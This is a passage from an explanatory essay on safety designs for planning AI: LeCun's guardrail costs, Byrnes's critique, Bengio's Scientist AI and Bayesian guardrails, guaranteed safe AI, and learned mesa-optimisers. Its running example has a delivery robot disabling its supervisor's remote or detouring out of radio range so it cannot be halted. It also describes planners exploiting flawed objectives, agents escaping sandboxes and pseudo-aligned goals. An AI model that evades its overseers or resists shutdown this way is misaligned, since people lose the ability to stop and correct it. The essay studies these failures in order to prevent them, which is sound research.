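The actor now looks for a plan with a lower *F*. LeCun makes every module differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a slight change to each action would change *F*. It then adjusts speed and steering to lower *F*. For a choice between two corridors, which can't be adjusted slightly, it can use a tree search like AlphaZero's. When the actor has found a plan with a low enough *F*, the robot carries out the first action, stores what happened in memory and starts again.

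The world model can also predict several possible futures, so the planner can judge each route by its average outcome or its worst one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is standing behind a blind corner in the short corridor, and a collision counts as −50 points. With the supervisor's remote in use, the short corridor was worth 7 points and the long one 5. On average, the risk of a collision lowers the short corridor's value by half a point to 6.5, so the robot still goes that way. If it plans for the worst case, the value drops by 50 points to −43, and the robot takes the long corridor.

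For longer tasks, LeCun wants planning at several levels. His example is a journey from his New York office to Paris, where the top-level plan is to reach an airport, the next is to catch a taxi, and the lowest is to walk down to the street. Guardrails apply at every level, so a plan that looks harmless in outline must also satisfy them when the machine works out the details.

### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

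LeCun says that such systems would be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or score the answers it gives, and adjust its parameters until it behaves well on those prompts. What the model learns about refusing dangerous requests is spread through billions of parameters, with no separate rule that every answer must pass.

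The argument behind the slogan is that training cannot cover every prompt a language model might receive. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the prompts that developers could ever train on. On prompts outside the training data, good behaviour depends on how the network generalises, which nobody can guarantee, and people who want to misuse the model can search for prompts where it fails. By contrast, a guardrail cost applies to every plan the planner considers, however strange the request that led to it.

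LeCun's Harvard slides also contain a more mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If a language model gets one token in a thousand wrong, a 1,000-token answer will be right 37 per cent of the time and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 per cent of the time. LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that a model never recovers from a mistake. LeCun has since said that language models are becoming "really good at generating code" (quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). Programs can run to thousands of tokens, and a single wrong token can break one, so at least one of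 the assumptions must be far from true.

The coverage argument is better, because no amount of fine-tuning or testing can prove a language model safe on every prompt, though a model might still fail very rarely. But the argument also applies to parts of LeCun's machine. Its perception and world model are trained networks, and their training covers few of the states the world could be in. A guardrail that is a trained network has the same weakness. The design guarantees that the planner looks for actions with a low computed cost on the states it predicts, but whether those actions are safe depends on the predictions and the cost.

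This could still be progress if writing a good cost function is easier than training good behaviour. LeCun argues that designing an objective is much simpler than programming behaviour directly. He also thinks it is more robust, because the agent can adapt when conditions change.

### A price on the disabled remote

The robot with the remote control shows the claim at its strongest. Its supervisor halts a fifth of its runs, so leaving the remote alone is worth 7 points, and switching off the radio receiver is worth 8. The engineers now add a guardrail cost of 5 for any predicted state in which the remote is disabled. The second plan falls to

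$$10 - 1 - 1 - 5 = 3,$$

and the planner leaves the receiver on. The change takes one line of code and works from the very next decision, with no retraining. If a trained policy had learned to switch off its receiver, the engineers would have to change its rewards, run it many more times and then check whether the habit had really gone.

How large must the guardrail be? In the earlier notation, disabling the remote gains *pV* − *c*, the expected loss it prevents minus what it costs to do. A guardrail *g* deters the planner when

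$$g > pV - c,$$

and for one delivery the right-hand side is only 1. Over several deliveries, it makes a great difference whether the planner counts the guardrail once or, as LeCun proposes, in every predicted state. The table treats each delivery as one state and assumes that the receiver, once off, stays off.

| Deliveries | Remote left alone | Remote disabled, guardrail counted once | Remote disabled, guardrail counted at every delivery |
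|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| 4 | 28 | 30 | 15 |
| 8 | 56 | 66 | 31 |

If the penalty applies only once, the robot disables its remote when it plans four or more deliveries ahead. If the penalty applies to every delivery, disabling the remote is never worthwhile, however far ahead the robot plans. LeCun's rule therefore removes the extra incentive to disable the remote that a longer horizon created in the earlier calculation.

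A large enough reward can outweigh a guardrail penalty. If one parcel is worth 100 points, leaving the remote alone scores 79 and disabling it scores 93, even with the guardrail. The engineers could raise the penalty, or have the planner reject every plan that includes a disabled remote. They also have to protect the guardrail's weight. If the configurator cut the weight to a tenth, disabling the remote would score 7.5 in the first calculation, and the robot would do it.

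Describing what the guardrail should forbid is harder. Suppose the robot can get to the office through a basement with no radio signal, and this detour loses 2 points for time and battery instead of 1. Nobody can halt the robot there, so the plan is worth 10 − 2 = 8. The receiver stays on throughout, so a guardrail that checks only the receiver has no effect. The engineers wanted to forbid any state in which the supervisor cannot stop the robot. To specify that, they need a world model that represents the supervisor, the signal and what the supervisor would do with it.

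### When the robot acts without planning

Planning is slow, and LeCun's machine can plan only one complex task at a time because it has only one world model. He therefore also gives it a trained policy. He calls acting by the policy Mode-1 and full planning Mode-2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking.

The policy learns from the planner. Training reduces the difference

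$$D\big(\check a_t,\, A(s_t)\big)$$

between the planner's chosen action *ǎ*ₜ and the policy's action *A*(*s*ₜ), so the machine gradually "compiles" its planning into quick reactions. LeCun describes the result as amortised inference, and it resembles how AlphaZero's search trains its network. The planner can also use the policy's action as a first proposal. In that case it still scores the finished plan, and the guardrails apply in full.

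The guardrails don't directly constrain the policy when it acts alone. LeCun says that the reactive process "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost", so the guardrails influence the policy only through the examples it learned from. If the planner always left the receiver on, the policy will most likely do the same in similar situations, but nothing checks its actions in unfamiliar ones. If the engineers add a guardrail to keep the robot out of a laboratory, the planner avoids it at once, but the policy drives through the laboratory until they retrain it. In this mode, LeCun's machine has the same coverage problem as a language model.

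The engineers could have the robot predict the result of each reflex and check it against the guardrails before it moves. LeCun's reactive mode already includes an optional one-step prediction, but he uses it to correct the world model after the robot has moved. A one-step check would catch the robot about to roll into someone but miss a harm ten steps away, and a longer check would use up much of the time that the policy was supposed to save. If Millidge is right, though, LeCun's machine would be more likely to invent a new way around a guardrail when it is planning, which is when the guardrails apply directly, than when it is running a policy that copies past plans.

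*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* identifies another way that a machine could make decisions its cost module doesn't govern. If engineers train all the modules together, the world model or the configurator might learn policies of its own. The cost module would then no longer account for everything the machine did, even though the diagram would still show it as a separate module.

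### Hunger, pain and curiosity

*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by Steven Byrnes, is the most detailed criticism of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes accepts much of LeCun's picture of how a future AI might work, but he thinks engineers who followed LeCun's suggestions for the cost module would probably build a machine that tries to escape human control.

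His first objection concerns the drives that LeCun names. A machine with a cost for a low battery has a reason to make sure people never leave it uncharged. It might charm them into charging it, or arrange to charge itself without asking. A machine with a cost for pain has a reason to take power away from anyone who might hurt it. A curious machine may expect its owners to run out of interesting things for it to do, which would give it a reason to get free of them. In each case the robot's inequality applies again, with *V* now standing for the discomfort the machine would avoid by controlling its own situation.

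Engineers could leave these drives out, but Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. Curiosity may be essential, since the world model needs varied experience to learn from. Useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also create the same incentive. He doesn't think treating the machine well would solve the problem either, because people with no concern for others also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and kind treatment doesn't make them kind.

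The machine would therefore need costs that make it care about people. LeCun's paper describes these in only a few phrases, such as finding human pain unpleasant, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would implement them. In his version, they record video from the robot's cameras and pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether anyone is in pain. The engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, with pain weighted negatively, and then freeze the network inside the intrinsic cost.

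Byrnes's worry about forced drugging applies here too. People strapped to beds on a heroin drip might deliriously thank the robot, and all five ratings could be perfect. He doesn't claim a robot would do exactly this, but he sees no strong reason to think it would avoid all such behavior.

Worse, a planner searches for such cases. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic must score plans unlike any the machine has tried, so both will sometimes be wrong. Suppose no plan deserves a score above 10, but one in a million gets 50 by mistake. Someone who samples a hundred plans will almost certainly never see the mistake, but a planner that examines ten million will find about ten such plans and choose one of them because they score highest. This is called model exploitation, which means choosing actions that score well only because the world model or the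 objective is wrong about them. Researchers have observed it in working planners.

One remedy is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar. Byrnes sees some promise in the idea, but the obvious versions would also stop the machine from learning and inventing. A strong penalty might stop the delivery robot from taking the long corridor on the day the short one is closed.

A commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module reads the machine's internal description of the world rather than raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the first kind of error less common, but that people would then have to label descriptions they may not understand. Using the internal description also creates a new difficulty, because the description changes as the world model learns, while the intrinsic cost must stay fixed. For example, the seventeenth number in the robot's description might mean "receiver off"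 when the engineers write the guardrail. After months of learning, it might mean something else, and the unchanged guardrail would then protect the wrong thing.

These objections are much stronger against cost terms for kindness, empathy or human control in general than against a limit on a robot arm's force, which engineers can define in terms of a sensor reading and test thoroughly. Byrnes doesn't think the harder problem of specifying terms like kindness is hopeless, since people have social instincts, but he warns that kindness may also depend on growing up with a human body among other humans. He wants researchers to solve this problem before they build the rest of the machine.

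### Repairs, and LeCun's reply

In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), Roman Leventov, a commenter on Byrnes's post, proposed changes to the design. The main change is an "Altruism Controller", which keeps statistics on how much of each plan's score comes from costs concerned with people and how much from costs concerned with power, resources or curiosity. The normal balance depends on the kind of plan. Saving energy may decide exactly how a robot moves its arm, but its plan for a whole day should mostly serve the people around it. If costs concerned with resources make up an unusually large share of the score for a day's plan, the controller makes the machine plan again at a higher level or adjusts the actor to propose a better plan.

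This would catch some bad plans, but only if the machine already has sound costs for human welfare. In the heroin example, nearly all of the plan's score comes from the costs that concern people, so the controller would detect nothing unusual. Leventov also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan shows good ethics, psychology, scientific method and so on. He admits that people disagree about these subjects, that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with its own parts could tamper with any of them. A commenter replied that they would have no idea what code to write, even if only one person's opinions mattered.

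In the discussion under Byrnes's post, Leventov suggested a more practical answer to the shifting internal description. The world model could learn so slowly that it changes only between versions of the machine, perhaps with little change over any five years. That would keep the guardrails attached to the right things, but the machine would lose much of its ability to learn from new experience, which is one of the main attractions of LeCun's design.

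Byrnes invited LeCun to work on the problem and asked him to say openly whether he thought it was worth working on. LeCun restated the guardrail proposal in his Harvard lecture the following year. His slides define a guardrail objective as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety", but the description of the architecture doesn't include a method for writing such terms.

A 2019 Facebook argument about AI risk between LeCun, Stuart Russell and others may explain why this troubles LeCun less than it troubles Byrnes. A commenter under *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* thought LeCun had in mind a series of safeguards that let people recover when an AI behaves badly, rather than giving the AI exactly the right values. On that view, the first guardrails don't have to be perfect, because the engineers will notice when the robot discovers the basement and write a better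 rule.

That approach has worked for many machines, and it would probably work for a robot that can do little more than carry parcels. But it depends on people noticing each failure and still being able to correct it. Byrnes worries about failures in which the machine hides what it is doing or prevents the correction, as the robot does when it goes where the remote cannot reach it. People can learn from such a failure if it happens early, in a weak machine, but they may not get a second attempt if it first happens in a very capable one.

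### AMI Labs

LeCun is now trying to build these systems at Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, a Paris-based company. He is its executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, co-founder of the health AI company Nabla, is chief executive. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a $3.5 billion valuation, from investors including Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. The article calls this the largest first funding round by any European startup.

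AMI Labs still makes LeCun's safety claim. On its website, it promises systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails", though the statement doesn't specify them. It lists its main applications as industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. In a factory, many of the dangers are temperatures, pressures and forces, for which engineers can write simple limits. Healthcare will be harder, because a guardrail against harming a patient has to distinguish a painful treatment from an injury.

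The News International reports that the company plans to go beyond factories and build a "universal world model" as the basis for a general intelligent system, with no definite date for its first release. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, LeCun said he hoped the approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer. A planner with a universal world model would make predictions about people, money and its own off switch, the things for which guardrails are hardest to write.

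LeCun remains unworried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, Forlini (2026) reports that he blamed AI agents' recent escapes from their developers' control on the leaky sandboxes meant to contain them. Constantin (2026) also notes this in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. LeCun is confident about guardrails for machines that are still some way off. In his April lecture at Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path towards human-level intelligence.

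## The case for a world model with no goals of its own

LeCun hopes to make a planner safe by giving it a good objective. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, would rather leave the objective out. The delivery robot switched off its receiver after its world model correctly predicted that nobody could then halt it. A safety engineer would want that prediction too. It led to harm because the robot also had an objective. Bengio therefore wants developers to build the world model by itself and keep it from acquiring goals.

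Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (actions it can take in the world) and goal-directedness, and that removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning, while a classifier that only learns to match its data is not, unless its designers give one class double weight. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have a great deal of knowledge but output only probabilities, and nothing in its training would favour one future over another.

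### Theories and questions

Scientist AI has two parts. The first proposes theories that would explain the data, in the form of causal claims in ordinary or formal language. Bengio and colleagues call this part the world model, though each theory is already a world model in the sense used so far. Given data *D*, a theory τ gets the weight

$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau).$$

The first factor, the prior, shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory. In the simplest version, a theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The second factor measures how well the theory predicts the data.

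The second part, the inference machine, takes a question *x* and a possible answer *y* and estimates the answer's probability by averaging over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\,P_\tau(y \mid x).$$

Nobody could compute this sum over all theories, so a neural network learns to approximate it, which is amortised inference in the original statistical sense. Much of the network's training data can come from simulations based on the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, where the rules fit on a page but playing well takes a large network. They expect to need real data mainly to find the rules.

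Most available data is text, and people write things that are false or self-serving. A language model learns to predict what people write, which may include their lies and their wish to stay alive. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose instead recording most text as the fact that someone made a claim. For example, a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record only that the page stated this. The claim itself would be a separate hypothesis, which should end up with a probability close to zero. They specify what this conversion must achieve but don't yet have a finished algorithm for it.

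### Forecasts that make themselves true

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), note that even a perfectly confined question-answering AI, or oracle, might trick its controllers into giving it more control. They assume that the oracle has the goal of escaping, and one of their remedies is to let it choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe. Bengio instead hopes to train a system with no goals of its own.

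Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing if a well-known forecaster calls it sound, and a 95 per cent chance if the forecaster predicts failure, because customers then withdraw their money. A prediction of survival would be right 90 per cent of the time, and a prediction of failure 95 per cent. If developers reward an AI forecaster for correct predictions, it will learn to predict failure, causing banks to fail even though nobody gave it that aim.

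The 2026 design therefore rules out any training signal that depends on what a prediction caused after its release. Developers cannot even use the accuracy of two trained versions after release to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant. This removes the incentive to ruin banks, but forecasts of 10 and 95 per cent would both still be accurate once published, so something has to choose between them. A separate program makes that choice, which brings a preference between outcomes back into the system, but its criteria are written in code that an auditor can read.

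### Checking another agent's plans

Scientist AI could also check another AI's proposed actions. Before the delivery robot moves, a guardrail program uses the predictor to estimate the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, such as "the supervisor cannot stop the robot", and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. The guardrail that checked only the receiver missed the detour through a basement with no radio signal. A predictor that correctly interpreted the description of the harm would give a high probability for both plans. The 2026 version compares the action's risk with the risk of doing nothing, so that it doesn't block an action because of dangers that would exist anyway.

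Bengio and colleagues say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Otherwise the agent could find harmful plans whose results the predictor gets wrong. An agent that keeps proposing plans until one passes is also, in effect, searching for the predictor's mistakes, so model exploitation remains a problem.

Plausible theories may also disagree about the risk. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a rule that would be cautious enough in that case. Suppose three theories give these estimates for one action:

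| Theory | Weight given the data | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The average probability of harm is about 0.10, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would allow the action. But if C is true, the action will almost certainly do harm. The first rule in the paper picks the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's estimate. Here that theory is C, whose estimate is 0.9, so the guardrail blocks the action.

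Let τ\* be the true theory, τ̃ the one this rule picks, and *H* the harm. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and can be listed one by one, and that τ\* had some weight at the start. Then, with probability 1, there comes a point after which

$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*, D) \le P(H \mid x, \tilde\tau, D)$$

always holds. With enough data the true theory has the largest weight, so another theory can only have a larger product if it predicts more harm. The theorem doesn't say how much data this takes.

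An agent's observations are not independent draws, because its own actions affect what it sees next. A second result drops that assumption. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it has kept. If

$$\alpha < \delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true risk, at any time or for any action. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps all three theories and gives 0.9, while α = 0.2 drops C and gives 0.02.

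But nobody knows *P*(τ\*), the weight the true theory had before any data came in. If it was one in a million and the designers want 95 per cent confidence, α has to be below 0.00000005. At that level, the guardrail may have to keep some very far-fetched theories. If even one of them predicted disaster from every action, the agent couldn't do anything.

The paper's experiment shows this trade-off with a simulated gambling machine that has ten levers and explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. An agent has up to 25 turns to learn which levers pay well. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α blocked almost everything, so the machine rarely exploded but the agent earned little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the machine often exploded. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging. At a threshold of 10 per cent, even a guardrail given the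 true risks had many explosions, because 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a combined 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. The threshold for a single action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept.

The second result also helps with ambiguities like the one in the robot's "received" button. A theory in which harm means *recorded* harm fits the data as well as the true one until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, if tampering counts as harm under the true theory.

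### What a verifier must prove

Engineers may want a safety guarantee before they switch on a machine such as a power-grid controller. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general form for such guarantees. It requires a world model, a safety specification that says which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier. The verifier has to show that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model, either with a proof or with a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. For a robot in a building, the verifier might have to show that, whatever people there do, the chance that the supervisor cannot halt the robot within two seconds is less than one in a million.

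The verifier's proof holds only "with respect to the world model". The model need not describe everything, but it should include all future effects that matter to the specification and, where possible, err towards including too much. If the robot's map wrongly showed a radio signal in the basement, the verifier could produce a valid proof of a claim that is false of the actual building. A more cautious model would assume there is no signal wherever nobody has measured one, so the verifier would reject the basement route.

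The Bayesian guardrail is one possible verifier. It checks each action as it comes up, because nobody could check every possible situation in advance. Guaranteed safe AI allows the system being checked to have goals, so that system could be LeCun's planner or a trained policy. But the approach requires a model of everything relevant to safety, and for a machine that deals with people, that model may be as hard to write as LeCun's guardrails.

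### A few lines of code

The most common objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into a runtime planner. A short program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to achieve some goal, carry out the action most likely to succeed, feed the result back to the predictor and repeat. If the goal is to deliver the parcel, the predictor would correctly output a probability of 0.8 with the receiver on and 1 with it off, so the program would switch the receiver off.

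Bengio and colleagues accept this, and in 2025 they warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent on purpose or by accident. As a technical remedy, they propose having another copy of the system check the program's actions. That copy should block the plan, because the plan would leave the supervisor unable to stop the robot. But whoever writes the program can leave out the check, and for such cases Bengio and colleagues rely on security around the system and on laws and treaties. The 2026 safety argument does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

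The objection therefore refutes any claim that a goal-free predictor makes the world safe from planners. The narrower claim is that the predictor adds no hidden goals to the ones people write into the program around it. This is still useful, because people could then learn the machine's goals by reading the program. But Byrnes's argument about ruthlessness would fully apply to that program, since it searches for the action with the highest score.

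### Planning what to think about

A strong predictor might also have to plan in order to predict well. To judge whether a mathematical conjecture is true, it has to choose which intermediate results to try, and it may do this best by predicting where each line of thought would lead. A system that plans its own computation could discover that more computers would improve its answers, or that a simpler world would be easier to predict. The predictor in the 2026 design already uses an "Explainer", a trained network that proposes useful intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof.

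Bengio and colleagues reply that training on a fixed dataset never rewards the system for getting computers or simplifying the world. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers. Training could still produce a goal-directed predictor by accident, and their main theorem puts a limit on the probability of a dangerous one:

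$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

A predictor is "dangerous" if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they would score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

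They expect *R* to be tiny, because serious harm would require many false assurances of safety that are consistent with one another. They expect *C* to be small because training never selects for consequences. The second expectation is weaker, because if planning makes predictions more accurate, training will favour predictors that plan, and *C* could be large if those predictors are also more often dangerous. The reply is that a hidden planner could do damage only by giving wrong answers about harm, which training penalises. But training penalises only errors on the questions it covers, and the penalty for a rare error on a crucial question might be very small.

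Consequence-invariance also has gaps. In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. A predictor that treated up and down alike couldn't drive the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards −5, but it could still drive the number towards zero. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words.

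### Competition, LawZero and Safeguarded AI

The third objection is that people will build agents anyway because agents are more useful. Someone has to act on a predictor's answers, while an agent can do the job itself. The 2025 paper argues at length that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous systems. Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor could still speed up research by suggesting hypotheses and experiments, and that it could act as a guardrail for the agents that companies insist on building. They also hope that countries will agree more easily to limit agents if they can get many of the benefits of AI without them.

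However, a company using the guardrail would have to run a second system as capable as its agent and accept that some useful actions get blocked. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but that claim is about the predictor's answers. It doesn't show that an agent with a guardrail can perform as well as one without.

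So far, the case for Scientist AI rests mainly on theory. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, released the safety argument in July 2026 with proposals for experiments to test its assumptions. It also said that its current research includes agentic extensions of Scientist AI. The full design calls for training the predictor from scratch, because a model that starts out as a language model may already have picked up human goals. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale.

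Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has changed course. Dalrymple ran it for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, originally to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he cancelled a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

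Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new plan from May 2026, she reports that the £18 million set aside for machine learning has gone to tools that help AI agents write software and other designs with proofs of correctness. She also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which lends some support to the objection about competition. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a formal proof that it works. Proving this is much easier for a firewall than for an agent acting freely in the world, because engineers can describe exactly what a firewall should do. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

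## The case that trained policies learn to plan

Millidge, LeCun and Bengio disagree about where a planner belongs, but their proposals all work best if designers know which parts of a machine plan. Training, however, could teach a network to carry out a search that nobody programmed. If this is common, choosing a trained policy over an explicit planner gives little protection. It could even increase the danger, because a learned planner has no separate objective for an engineer to read or edit.

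### Why training might produce a search

The standard argument comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's mechanism, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks may also do no searching of their own. Those that do are called mesa-optimisers, from a Greek word for "below", because they are one level below the training process that produced them.

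They expect varied tasks to favour such networks, and give a simple model of why. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies *P* bits. The environment contains *N* situations that each need a completely different policy, so tuning done in training has to be shared among them. A search at runtime works only on the situation at hand. If it takes *f*(*x*) bits of training to build a network that can do *x* bits of search, each situation receives

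$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x,$$

and the best training result is the one with the *x* that makes this largest. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*².

| Different situations | Bits per situation without search | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with that search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Search adds almost nothing when there are only 10 situations. With 1,000, tuning alone gives each situation 10 bits, so it is better to spend all of training building a search that supplies 100 bits.

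Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The least realistic is probably that the situations have nothing in common. A delivery robot that has learned to go round one obstacle has usually learned something that helps with the next, and a good rule of thumb can cover thousands of situations without any search.

Training may also produce a search when situations share a common structure, because a search can be a very short description of good behaviour. The route through a maze with 200 forks takes 200 bits to write down, one for each choice of left or right, so the routes through 1,000 such mazes take 200,000 bits. A program that can find its way through any maze stays the same length however many mazes there are. Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple functions, so training may arrive at the general program. Hubinger and colleagues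 think this could happen even with a single long maze, if the pressure towards simplicity were strong enough.

Other pressures work against search. If training penalises slow answers, it favours networks with ready-made rules. Training also proceeds by small changes that mostly have to improve the score, and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that many networks were collections of well-tuned rules, because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. They also guessed that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well, and researchers have since looked inside such a network.

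### The world model in a capable policy

A planner also needs a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any policy that can achieve a wide enough range of goals contains the information needed to predict its environment.

Their agent receives a goal together with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the lift, pressing the button and then entering the office, or a choice between two such sequences. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The agent can see the whole state. Its depth *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. Its failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of a perfect agent, so if a perfect agent would achieve a goal with probability *q*, this one must achieve it with probability at least (1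 − δ)*q*.

An observer can recover the world model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 80 per cent of the time when a robot presses its button, and the observer wants to find that number without looking inside the robot. The robot must turn left or right, then press the button ten times, returning to it after each attempt. Turning left wins if the door opens at most *r* times, and turning right wins if it opens more than *r* times. For *r* = 7, the chance of more than seven openings is 68 per cent, so a perfect agent turns right. For *r* = 8, the chance of more than eight is 38 per cent, so it turns left. From this switch at eight out of ten, the observer can infer that the probability is about 0.8, and more presses per bet would give a more exact estimate. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome.

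An imperfect agent switches at a slightly wrong place, which makes the estimate less accurate. If *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* the recovered one, the theorem guarantees that

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 6 percentage points when the goal depth *n* is 101 and 0.6 points when *n* is 10,001. When *n* is 2, the limit is 60 points, which is useless. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. Even for an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible, the error is at most 1.8 points when *n* is 10,001.

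The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot recover any information about the transition probabilities from a policy that is optimal only for goals achieved by its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. The 2026 paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* claims the result also holds for agents that see only part of the state, which the original proof doesn't cover.

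None of this proves that the agent searches. A hypothetical robot could look up every action in an enormous table that a planner filled in beforehand with the best action for every state and goal. The observer's bets would work perfectly on this robot and recover the door's 80 per cent, even though it never searches. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. No real machine could hold a table that large, so a real policy has to store the information more compactly. That makes the argument from compression relevant again, though it is plausible and not a proof.

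The theorem may also be useful for safety. Bengio's guardrail and the verifiers of guaranteed safe AI need a good world model, and Richens and colleagues suggest extracting one from the capable policy. But the method relies on the agent trying to win the observer's bets, and an agent that had learned to pursue something else could give misleading answers.

### Goals that outgrow their training

Nobody chooses a learned planner's goal directly. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward, so training could produce either goal. In a building with blue doors and red boxes, an agent with the second goal would navigate skilfully to the boxes. They call this pseudo-alignment, and it worries them more than ordinary failure because the agent is still capable but pursues an unintended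 goal.

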